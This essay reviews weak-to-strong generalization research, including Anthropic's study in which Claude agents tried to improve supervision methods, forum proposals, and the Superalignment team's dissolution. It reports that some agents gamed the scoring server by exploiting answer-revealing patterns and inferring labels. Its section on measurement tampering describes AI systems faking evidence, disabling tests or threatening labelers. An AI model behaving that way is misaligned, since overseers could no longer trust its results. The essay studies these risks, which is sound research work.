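The largest reported improvement on preference data came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellows program, and two of its five authors had also worked on the 2023 paper. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst.

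For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different broad suggestion, such as filtering the data, then designed and ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others.

The four human-tuned methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The auxiliary confidence loss is not on this list, so the study doesn't show how it compares with the agents' methods. But one of those methods, with a PGR of 0.93, also rewards confidence. It shows the student the same two replies in both orders and scores its predictions as follows:

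score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p₂ is the corresponding probability after the replies are swapped. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. If the student gives one reply 90% when it comes first, and gives the other reply 10% when that one comes first, the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it gives 90% to whichever reply comes first, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

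This corrects a weakness of the original loss, which would reinforce a confident preference for whatever came first. It doesn't remove Greenblatt's objection, because a student that always preferred the longer reply would be confident and consistent. To avoid this, the method searches the student's activations for a direction that could represent the better reply, uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better", and gives less weight to training examples where the direction and the labels disagree. All of this helped on the data the agents worked with, but it would give little protection against a bias that the labels share.

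The result is good evidence for the 2023 paper's claim that weak-to-strong generalization can be improved. It also counts against EleutherAI's suggestion, at least as a general rule. The Anthropic experiments used models of similar size and showed that existing methods had failed to elicit much of what the models knew, although on a different task.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, however. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Picking the best of many scored attempts favors lucky ones. Some agents also gamed the test by exploiting patterns in the data that gave away the answers or by using the server's scores to work out individual labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Wen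 and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them.

Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to math and coding problems, adjusting only their settings. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second achieved 0.75 on math but worsened performance on coding. The second method relied heavily on what the student could do without any training, and the student was much weaker at judging code than math.

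This makes Greenblatt's inference less convincing than it was in 2023, since one method improved results on three tasks. But it worked better on some tasks than others, and the agents found it with the help of an answer key. The second method shows the risk of trusting a method beyond the tasks people can grade, because they could not have foreseen the problem with coding from its success on chat and math.

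Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. It improved the result by half a point, within the range of random variation. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the methods that scored above 0.9 may not have been tested on that system.

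The method takes the untrained student's preferences between replies, estimates when the weak labels are likely to be wrong, and combines the preferences and weak labels into corrected labels. On the production data, the student's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Like the confidence loss, the method needs a student whose judgments are already better than its supervisor's and clear enough to use. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit those judgments because they only prompted the model for an immediate choice between A and B. They have not tried letting it reason before it answers.

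## What did forum researchers propose to do with the idea?

Several forum responses from December 2023 were research proposals rather than objections. The broadest came from Ansh Radhakrishnan, with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. Radhakrishnan thinks anyone who proposes a scalable oversight method or a weak-to-strong method should compare it with methods of the other kind and with combinations of the two.

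### Better labels and better generalization together

Ansh's first example of a combination produces a reward model:

1. A language model writes two replies to a request, such as two versions of a program that backs up files.
2. A human rater asks the same model to criticize both replies. It might point out that one version deletes the old backup before checking the new one.
3. The rater picks the better reply and records how confident they are.
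4. Developers train the reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with an added loss that rewards confident predictions.

The critiques should prevent some labeling mistakes, and the last step should keep the model from learning some of the rest. But the two parts may interfere with each other. The auxiliary confidence loss helps most when the student is much more capable than its supervisor, and good critiques narrow that gap. The loss also failed on preference comparisons in OpenAI's experiments, and this protocol uses the same kind of data. Keeping only the confident comparisons has a different weakness, because a persuasive but mistaken critique could make the rater confident in the wrong reply.

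*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related combination on the SciQ science questions. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion. Before the supervisor labeled each answer, untrained copies of the larger model helped it by either supplying background facts or debating whether the answer was right.

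| Help for the supervisor | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background facts | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background facts, combining 11 runs | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Background facts made the labels 7.3 points more accurate, but the student gained only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that the helper and the student started out as the same model, so the helper mostly gave the supervisor information the student already had.

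Debate didn't help at all, and Sang and colleagues suspect that the small supervisor couldn't follow the long arguments. Ansh had warned that critiques and debates are useful only to a supervisor that can follow basic instructions, whereas generalization research is most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. In 2023 it was hard to meet both conditions, and OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisor was much too weak to use a critique.

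Later results with debate are better. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) gave the weak model the debaters' arguments while training it on correct labels, and combined several weak models. Strong models trained on the resulting labels did better on OpenAI's language benchmarks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied only the labeling step, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In one pair, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%, so a large gap no longer rules out this kind of help. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging for Ansh's protocol because the protocol uses critiques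 without a full debate.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers. The judge also did less of its own checking once it had a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a human rater could easily make the same mistake.

The evidence on people is thinner. In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes an OpenAI experiment in which people judged whether code was correct without running it. Those helped by a model trained to point out bugs did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

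Ansh's other example starts with a person who splits a task into parts and gives them to a weaker model. Developers then train a stronger model to imitate this arrangement, adding random noise to the labels so that it doesn't just learn to simulate its supervisors. Noise alone had not made OpenAI's student models more accurate.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model write critiques of a stronger model's work, which the stronger model then learns from. The weak model only has to suggest a useful revision, so it can help even when it can't reliably judge the answer itself. The approach depends heavily on the quality of the critiques, and the training method filters out the bad ones.

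### Hard tasks that people can check

Ansh doubts the natural ranking of tasks by difficulty, which puts tasks people can do at the bottom, tasks they can only check in the middle, and tasks they can neither do nor check at the top. Under this ranking, a model trained on the easier tasks would have to generalize to harder ones. Ansh's reason is that people's ability to check a task depends partly on how much work they have put into it. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as alignment research, but people have worked on cryptography for much longer and are better at judging the results.

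Developers could therefore train a model on cryptography, using reliable labels from experts, and hope that it does equally good work in alignment research. The model would have to apply what it had learned to a new subject, but not to harder problems. Ansh guesses that this kind of generalization is easier and would be enough for most of the work of making the first transformative AI systems safe. Models would probably have to generalize to harder problems later, but by then safety research should have advanced a lot. Experts could also use cryptography to test a supervision method on the same model they planned to deploy, since they would know the right answers.

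The distance between the old subject and the new one matters a great deal. Ansh, who claims little knowledge of cryptography, is thinking of a move to another branch of computer science. A move from cryptography to population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, would probably be harder than a move to more difficult cryptography. Alignment research includes work close to cryptography, such as checking whether a training method has a security flaw, and work closer to ethics, such as deciding what an honest answer would be when the truth is misleading.

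*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) supports Ansh's caution about harder problems. The researchers ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them and divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and sometimes made models worse on distant ones. Earlier studies disagree about this. In one, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

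Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were only weakly related to what was hard for the models. This is another reason to doubt the ranking, and it is also a problem for Ansh's proposal. If people can't tell what is hard for a model, they can't be sure that cryptography and alignment research are equally hard for it.

Kordi and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects, but *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a small test of it. Its method uses correct answers from one dataset to train a classifier that predicts whether a student model knows the answer to a question. If the classifier predicts that it does, the student trains on its own answer instead of the weak label. With a classifier trained on commonsense reading questions, the student reached 90.7% on SciQ, compared with 88.1% for plain finetuning. The method reached about 89.9% without the classifier,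 so transfer accounts for only part of a small gain. The two sets of quiz questions are also much more alike than cryptography and alignment research.

Ansh does not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on a model that schemes against its developers, but doesn't consider this problem fatal.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Because of his doubts about salience, Greenblatt suggested working on a narrower problem, measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the evidence people use to judge its work. The system might replace a camera feed with fake footage, disable software tests or threaten the people who write the labels.

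In the general weak-to-strong problem, supervisors can be wrong because a task is too hard for them. In measurement tampering, the measurements would be good enough if nobody had interfered with them, so a detector only has to identify whether the AI tampered, not the right answer to every question.

Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program, and three tests measure whether it succeeded. Greenblatt relies on two differences between tampering and honest work:

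- **Failed attempts may leave evidence.** An agent that tries to edit the tests might not have permission, and the computer would log the refused request. An agent that merely writes bad code leaves no such evidence.
- **The measurements agree for different reasons.** When the agent really repairs the program, all three tests pass because the program works. When it cheats, they pass because it changed them.

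Developers would also need some trusted runs, which they know are free of tampering. A model trained to predict test results may represent passes in trusted runs the same way as other real passes, but faked passes differently. Researchers could look for this difference in the model's internal activations, even when the test results are identical.

Greenblatt thinks this is considerably more likely to work than a fully general solution, though it would be useful in fewer situations. He admits that his team has no precise definition of measurement tampering, so they can't always tell whether a dataset has the right structure. Wen and colleagues found a borderline case when they had Claude agents work on weak-to-strong methods. On the math data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak labels or the student's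 knowledge. The agents hadn't changed the measurement, but it no longer measured what the researchers cared about.

Clearer cases have now occurred. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents disabled checks in code, leaked labels or falsified metrics.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that detecting bad behavior in a finished system was less than 5% of the problem, and that the rest was building an AI that doesn't behave badly. Developers could use the detector during training, but a measure tends to stop being reliable when someone optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). An agent that loses reward whenever the detector catches it can respond by tampering less or by hiding the tampering better. The commenter argued that developers would have to keep updating their standards for bad behavior during training, which would remove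 much of the advantage of the narrower problem.

A defender of the method replied with a more specific plan. Human raters would read a report on everything the AI did and how it affected things like the code, a bank account and customer reviews. Developers would then train the AI on these ratings. The detector would lower the reward if the AI had tampered with any part of this process, including the report. The raters would supply the changing standards, so the detector could stay the same. The defender mainly hopes that, inside the AI, tampering looks clearly different from honest work.

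This deals with the changing standards, but not with hiding. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that learns from user ratings and can shift gradually from pleasing users to manipulating them, with no sharp boundary for a detector to find. The first commenter added that training would discourage the AI from developing such a boundary internally. The defender had already conceded there would be gray areas, but expected careful analysis of many measurements to keep them from being catastrophic.

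Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment on whether a detector keeps working when developers train a model against it. Without such evidence, the proposal is more convincing as a way to catch obvious tampering, such as rewritten test files, than as a way to prevent subtle manipulation.

### Letting the student ask questions

The students in OpenAI's experiments had no say in which examples their supervisors labeled. A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread proposed that the student choose its own examples, an approach called active learning. The commenter modeled the procedure on the scientific method:

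1. The student reasons about the same cases several times, and notes where it reaches conflicting hypotheses about how the supervisor labels.
2. It ranks these conflicts by how many of its own answers would change if it resolved them.
3. It writes new test cases that should resolve the most important conflicts and are simple enough for the supervisor to label accurately.
4. It sends these cases to the supervisor.
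5. Developers regularly retrain it on the new labels.

Suppose a student has to infer whether its supervisor prefers correct answers or long ones. If the correct answer is also the longer one in most of the training data, thousands of ordinary labels may barely help. The student could request a comparison between a short correct answer to an arithmetic question and a long wrong one. If the supervisor follows its preference 90% of the time, choosing the short answer multiplies the odds that it prefers correct answers by nine. A second such choice brings the total increase to a factor of 81.

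The proposal assumes that the student separately predicts the supervisor's label and the correct answer. The student might predict that flattery will earn a reply a higher rating, but also that people dislike being manipulated once they notice it. It should then lower its estimate of how good the reply is, even though it predicts a high rating from the supervisor. The commenter thought GPT-4 could probably work this out, and suggested letting the student ask people when it was unsure.

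However, step 3 can't separate the two hypotheses that matter most for imitation, which are that the supervisor labels what is correct and that it labels what it believes. Both predict the same label whenever the supervisor is right, so only a case the supervisor gets wrong can distinguish them, but the procedure requires cases the supervisor will label accurately. Active learning could therefore clarify what a supervisor wants, but the student would still need some other reason to follow the truth when the supervisor is mistaken.

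*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the closest later method, in which the student uses weak labels only for questions it probably can't answer itself. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on SciQ, and from 0.04 to 0.15 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. But the student doesn't write any questions for its supervisor, so the results are little evidence for or against the commenter's idea.

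### Where Leike would use it

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike argues that either approach could be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expects developers to use both. He lists eight possible ways to combine them. In one, which is close to Ansh's first example, people use AI assistance to compare replies, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons with their best weak-to-strong method. In another, people judge debates, and a powerful model learns to extend their judgments to new debates.

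Developers could also reserve weak-to-strong generalization for cases where oversight is unavailable, such as tasks that are as hard to check as to do, conditions that change after deployment, and subjects with very few labels. Relying on it in these cases is the "leap of faith" that Leike would rather avoid. Good results in other settings would help, as would a few extremely expensive checks, but developers still couldn't verify most of what the model did.

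Another option is to train a system with scalable oversight and use a weak-to-strong reward model only to evaluate it. If the two methods disagreed, developers would know to look more closely. Agreement would be less informative, because both could reflect the same human mistakes.

Many of the combinations depend on a reward model, and Leike says the team had not yet studied how well one trained this way would withstand optimization. Even if a reward model judges 95% of ordinary replies correctly, a chatbot trained to score highly may learn to produce the kinds of reply it misjudges. This is the same Goodhart objection raised against the tampering detector.

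In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, though the team's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the labelled tasks of this kind don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques help little. The gains that Elasky and colleagues and Sang and colleagues reported came from code, logic and science questions, which do have clear answers.

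### A technique or a model of a problem?

Ansh and Leike both discuss weak-to-strong generalization as a method that developers can combine with others. The January 2025 forum post raised the question of whether it was a method at all. If the small supervisor is only an analogy for a human, the setup is a model of a problem that researchers can use to test possible solutions, as engineers use a wind tunnel to test wings.

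The questioner also asked why anyone would train a strong model on a weak model's labels when the strong model could write the labels itself, if it isn't deceptive. Developers usually wouldn't, because the weak model is only a stand-in for a person.

In a reply to the post, Charlie Steiner uses "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean a research area and the phenomenon it studies. Steiner wouldn't call it a technique until someone specified how people would give demonstrations and how the student would use them. Steiner thinks the eventual aim should still be to have humans as the weak teachers, and that a trusted weaker AI could sometimes supply extra training data, but developers shouldn't rely on that alone.

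Researchers have not settled on one usage of "weak-to-strong generalization". *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats it as a problem and describes scalable oversight as an approach to it. The November 2025 essay calls it "an approach to alignment". The essay's version is similar to an older proposal in which people and AI assistants together produce the labels, except that it leaves out the assistants. Wen and colleagues also treat it as a problem and accept any solution, "with or without leveraging generalization".

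In the paper's reward modeling results, plain finetuning on weak labels recovered about 10% of the gap. That is a failure if the finetuning is OpenAI's proposed technique, but if it is the baseline in a test, the low figure shows that the test is hard enough to be worth using. If it is a test, the agents' PGR of 0.97 would show that they found a method that does well on it, but not whether the method would work with human supervisors.

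Steiner's definition fits the paper best, because it separates the experimental setup from the methods that Burns and colleagues tried in it. The confidence loss is specific enough to count as a technique, but the virtual evidence proposal is not yet. If the confidence loss fails on a task, researchers can replace it and keep the setup. But if small models' mistakes are too unlike people's, any technique's success in the setup would be weak evidence that it works under human supervision.

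## How far did the authors answer their critics?

In January 2025, someone asked whether the authors regarded weak-to-strong generalization as a technique or a test. The person had already looked in Appendix G, and complained that it mentions weak-to-strong techniques without giving a concrete idea of what one would look like. None of the paper's twelve authors replied, though a short comment from one of them could have answered the question.

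The paper's authors said little in the threads about it. Gao's linkpost has no commentary, and nothing identifies any commenter on either linkpost as an author. They did respond to some of the same objections elsewhere, mainly in Leike's essay and in a public talk in February 2024, but they answered some of the forum's concerns much better than others.

### Replies in the threads and under Leike's essay

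The comment most likely to be an author's reply is a single line recommending Appendix G, posted in answer to the long comment about the analogy. It is unclear who wrote it. It does not appear in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's list of Leike's comments, so it probably wasn't Leike. Gao had posted the link and may have been watching the thread, but that is a guess. Even if an author wrote the line, it adds no argument beyond those in the paper, and the commenter never said whether the appendix helped.

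Leike recommends the same appendix in a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. The essay isn't a reply to the forum, but his reluctance to take a "leap of faith" on generalization matches some of the doubts there. He seems to have held a similar view before the paper came out. In an earlier forum comment, he expected scalable oversight to be a large part of aligning the first AI systems that do alignment research, with generalization from easy to hard tasks as one of several other core parts.

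Two reader comments are visible under the essay. In one, a reader asks whether the method would also work for values such as equality and justice. The other reads, in full, "Okay you can start up again now JL." Leike answered neither. The first deserved an answer, because the longest comment on the Alignment Forum raised much the same problem.

Leike had partly answered the criticism about philosophy before the paper existed, in a discussion linked by the LessWrong commenter who doubted that the hard questions could wait. Leike had conceded that he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophical work is often much harder to evaluate. He wasn't sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it. He found it easier to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very difficult to refute than making equally persuasive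 false claims about mathematics or data.

Wei Dai told Leike that training AI to do philosophy could turn out three ways. It could work, it could clearly fail, or it could appear to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled everyone. Dai worried about both kinds of failure and asked how Leike could still be optimistic overall. Leike doubted that people would need to solve many new philosophical problems, but Dai thought even a few could be a big problem.

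Leike's concession supports the later objection to Appendix G, because his optimism about automated research depends on people being able to recognize good work.

Gao had raised a related doubt in an older forum discussion, arguing that things could still go badly even if a superhuman AI had human concepts somewhere inside it. This is compatible with the paper, whose argument also requires weak labels to bring those concepts out. But it shows that at least one author already shared some of the critics' caution.

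### Questions at the February talk

Burns and Izmailov presented the paper on the OpenAI Forum, a community the company runs. In the recording, which OpenAI posted on 26 February 2024, nobody mentions the LessWrong or Alignment Forum threads, but the audience raises some of the same worries.

One person was uneasy about the auxiliary confidence loss because it encourages the strong model to trust its own judgment over its supervisor's. They asked whether an aligned supervisor's good properties would still carry over to the student. Burns replied that he had in mind human supervisors trying to communicate the behavior they wanted to a model more capable than themselves, and that he didn't really think of the method as passing alignment from one model to another.

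This clarifies the analogy, but the worry applies just as much to human supervisors. Suppose a hospital's staff label it unacceptable to share a patient's records with relatives without permission, but the model is confident that sharing them is acceptable because it would help the patient. The loss reinforces the model's answer whether the staff have made a factual mistake or give privacy more weight than the model does. Burns said he had two more points to make, but the conversation moved on to which tasks to try, and he didn't return to the loss.

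Burns's answer about tasks was more useful. He argued that if developers could get a model to try its best to say whether statements are true, it would basically be honest, and they could use all of its knowledge by asking it questions. He also suggested having the model judge whether behavior follows an instruction or, more narrowly, separate clearly dangerous code or behavior from clearly safe code or behavior. The narrower task would avoid much of the forum's objection about values, since people who disagree about medical privacy can agree that a program shouldn't wipe a hospital's database. Burns left it to future experiments to show which task would be easiest.

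A researcher from Nvidia asked whether more weakly labeled data could push performance gap recovered (PGR) above 1. Izmailov thought this shouldn't happen in the paper's setup except through random noise, and warned that more data could even lower PGR. He explained that a large network contains a smaller one as part of its architecture, so with enough training it could learn to give exactly the supervisor's answers. The November 2025 essay starts from much the same worry, so an author had already agreed with the critic on this point. Izmailov added that the confidence loss reduced the problem in the paper's experiments, but he didn't say whether it would still do so with unlimited data, which is the case the essay is about.

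The same researcher suggested training several weak models on different data, so that they would make different mistakes, and relying on the answers the models agreed on. Izmailov took this to be about agreement between student and supervisor, and explained how the team measured that. The suggestion was a good one, as Sang and colleagues later got slightly more accurate labels by combining several runs, although this would not remove mistakes that all the supervisors share.

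When another audience member asked about scalable oversight, Burns called it and weak-to-strong generalization "totally complementary". Burns said one might take developers two-thirds of the way and the other the remaining third, and that part of the Superalignment team was already working on oversight. Ansh had a similar view of how the two fit together, but also wanted experiments comparing each approach with the other and with combinations of both. Burns presented none in the talk.

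Burns mentioned another limitation, which was that the experiments used mostly classification tasks that a model could do in a single pass, without first reasoning in writing. He said the team would work on extending the experiments.

The team also hoped that outside researchers would take up the open questions. Burns said its grants program had just closed after receiving many thousands of applications. In his December 2023 talk, he had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, which OpenAI then moved into the grants program. At the end of the February event, the host offered to pass on unanswered questions and hoped the speakers would return in six months with more research, but by then the team no longer existed.

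### What happened to the team?

Fortune (2024) reported on 15 May that Sutskever had announced he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade, and that Leike had posted "I resigned" immediately afterward. Aschenbrenner had already left, reportedly because OpenAI fired him for leaking.

Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help achieve its safety goals. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that, according to the company, this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started merging the team into the rest of its research before the team's leaders announced they were leaving.

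Fortune (2024) reported on 28 May that Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and had accused the company of neglecting safety culture in favor of "shiny products". His account doesn't contradict OpenAI's, since he was explaining why he quit and the company was explaining a reorganization. But his account makes it less likely that the reorganization was purely administrative.

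OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety and security decisions across OpenAI's projects. It therefore could not simply take over the paper's unfinished experiments, and Fortune overstated the resemblance by describing it as a new team with the same charge.

Izmailov had moved to a team working on reasoning by the February talk, three months before the dissolution. Kirchner and Leike later worked together on the Anthropic study of automated research. The press mostly covered the team's leaders, so there is less public information about the other seven authors: Baker, Burns, Chen, Ecoffet, Gao, Joglekar and Wu.

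The conference version of the paper appeared in July 2024, after the team had disbanded, and listed all twelve authors. It uses softer wording about whether human feedback will work for superhuman models, which makes the claim easier to defend, but nothing connects that change to the forum's criticism. Aschenbrenner's page about the paper covers the main idea, the headline GPT-4 result and the paper's selection for an oral presentation at the conference, but not the failure on reward modeling or any of the objections.

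### One author's reported reason for stopping

The only later explanation from an author comes second-hand, through the November 2025 essay. Its writer contacted one of the paper's authors, who said the method wasn't pursued because it occasionally failed. The essay doesn't name the author or quote the reply.

In the essay, "they haven't been working on it" could refer to that one person or to the whole group. It is also unclear whether the author had tried to fix the method and failed, or had decided from the original results that it wasn't worth pursuing. The failure on reward modeling is a likely reason, since the essay mentions the contact just after discussing it, but the report doesn't give a reason.

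Disappointment is a plausible explanation. In February 2024, Burns said the team didn't really understand why reward modeling had gone so badly, and Izmailov said they were still looking for a satisfactory method. EleutherAI's later attempts to improve on plain finetuning also mostly failed, even on the language tasks where the original results were best. But Burns had seemed optimistic in the talk, and said there was a lot of room for better methods. If disappointment was the reason, either the authors disagreed about the method's prospects or some of them changed their minds afterward.

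Giving up on a method also doesn't explain why nobody described what went wrong. A short account of failed experiments would have helped the forum decide, for instance, whether Greenblatt was right to take the lack of a reliable technique as evidence against a general solution. Researchers rarely publish such accounts, a complaint Wen and colleagues make about science in general. They suggest that AI research agents could help because the agents record every failed idea by default.

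### Does the 2026 study answer the critics?

Leike and Kirchner, two of the original authors, still considered the problem worth solving and returned to it at Anthropic. Their study with Wen and others doesn't discuss the forum's objections, but some of its design choices are relevant to them.

The study's memorization-resistant datasets partly address the LessWrong commenter's suspicion about leakage, but not the broader version of it. The researchers also included a prompting baseline, using a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimized for models with only pretraining. This is closer to the long comment's question about why developers wouldn't just tell the model what they wanted. But that commenter had proposed first training the model on a wide variety of instructions, and the study's student was a base model without that training. A fair test would give an instruction-trained model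 a clear request and compare its performance with that of the best weak-to-strong method on the same tasks.

The study barely addresses the objections about human supervisors. Its weak supervisor is still a small language model, so it doesn't show whether a student would copy mistakes that people make and describe all over the internet. The chat task still treats human preferences as the correct answers. The researchers also kept the simplification Burns had mentioned in 2024, since all three tasks are binary classification. The lack of written reasoning may also help explain the disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4.

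The study provides some evidence about automated alignment research, the larger plan in Appendix G. Wen and colleagues found that they could understand and check the agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for research where an experiment produces a score. But Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

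This is somewhat circular, given the original plan. Appendix G treats weak-to-strong generalization as one of the tools for making an automated researcher trustworthy, but in 2026 automated researchers were improving the weak-to-strong methods. The answer key made this reasonably safe because people could check the scores and disqualify entries that cheated. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let them extend automated research to problems without such a key, but those are the problems that worried the critics.

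### Why were the authors so quiet?

The main threads date from December 2023, and no reply in them can be confidently credited to an author. The team's dissolution five months later could have prevented later replies, but it couldn't have caused the lack of replies before then.

Other explanations would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
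| Authors left OpenAI | Those who stayed kept discussing the paper, while those who left stopped |
| Priorities changed | Authors stayed active in public but discussed other work |
| Results were disappointing | The team ran follow-up experiments in early 2024, and most of them failed |
| Old threads lose readers | Threads about similar papers went quiet just as fast, even when the research team stayed together |

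Leike's record fits none of these perfectly. He was once an active commenter who thanked people for criticizing OpenAI's alignment plan and said he would be excited to see more critiques. But as of October 2025, his newest listed forum comments were still replies from the older discussion with Wei Dai, so he had apparently stopped commenting there before the paper came out. He continued to write essays and later returned to the research problem, so he seems to have lost interest in the forum rather than in the subject.

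A change of priorities fits Gao better. Gao kept commenting on the Alignment Forum, often at length, but largely about sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. Izmailov's move to a reasoning team, which came before the dissolution, also suggests a change of focus. The reason given for the unnamed author in the November 2025 essay is disappointing results. The authors may have had different reasons, and establishing more than that would require dated research notes or interviews.

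Ordinary loss of interest is the easiest explanation to test. Someone could count the authors' replies under a few dozen linkposts to AI safety papers from late 2023 and compare teams that stayed together with teams that broke up. The comparison should account for how many comments each post received, since Gao's linkpost had only four on the Alignment Forum. If most authors replied once or not at all under posts with so few comments, the silence here would need no special explanation.
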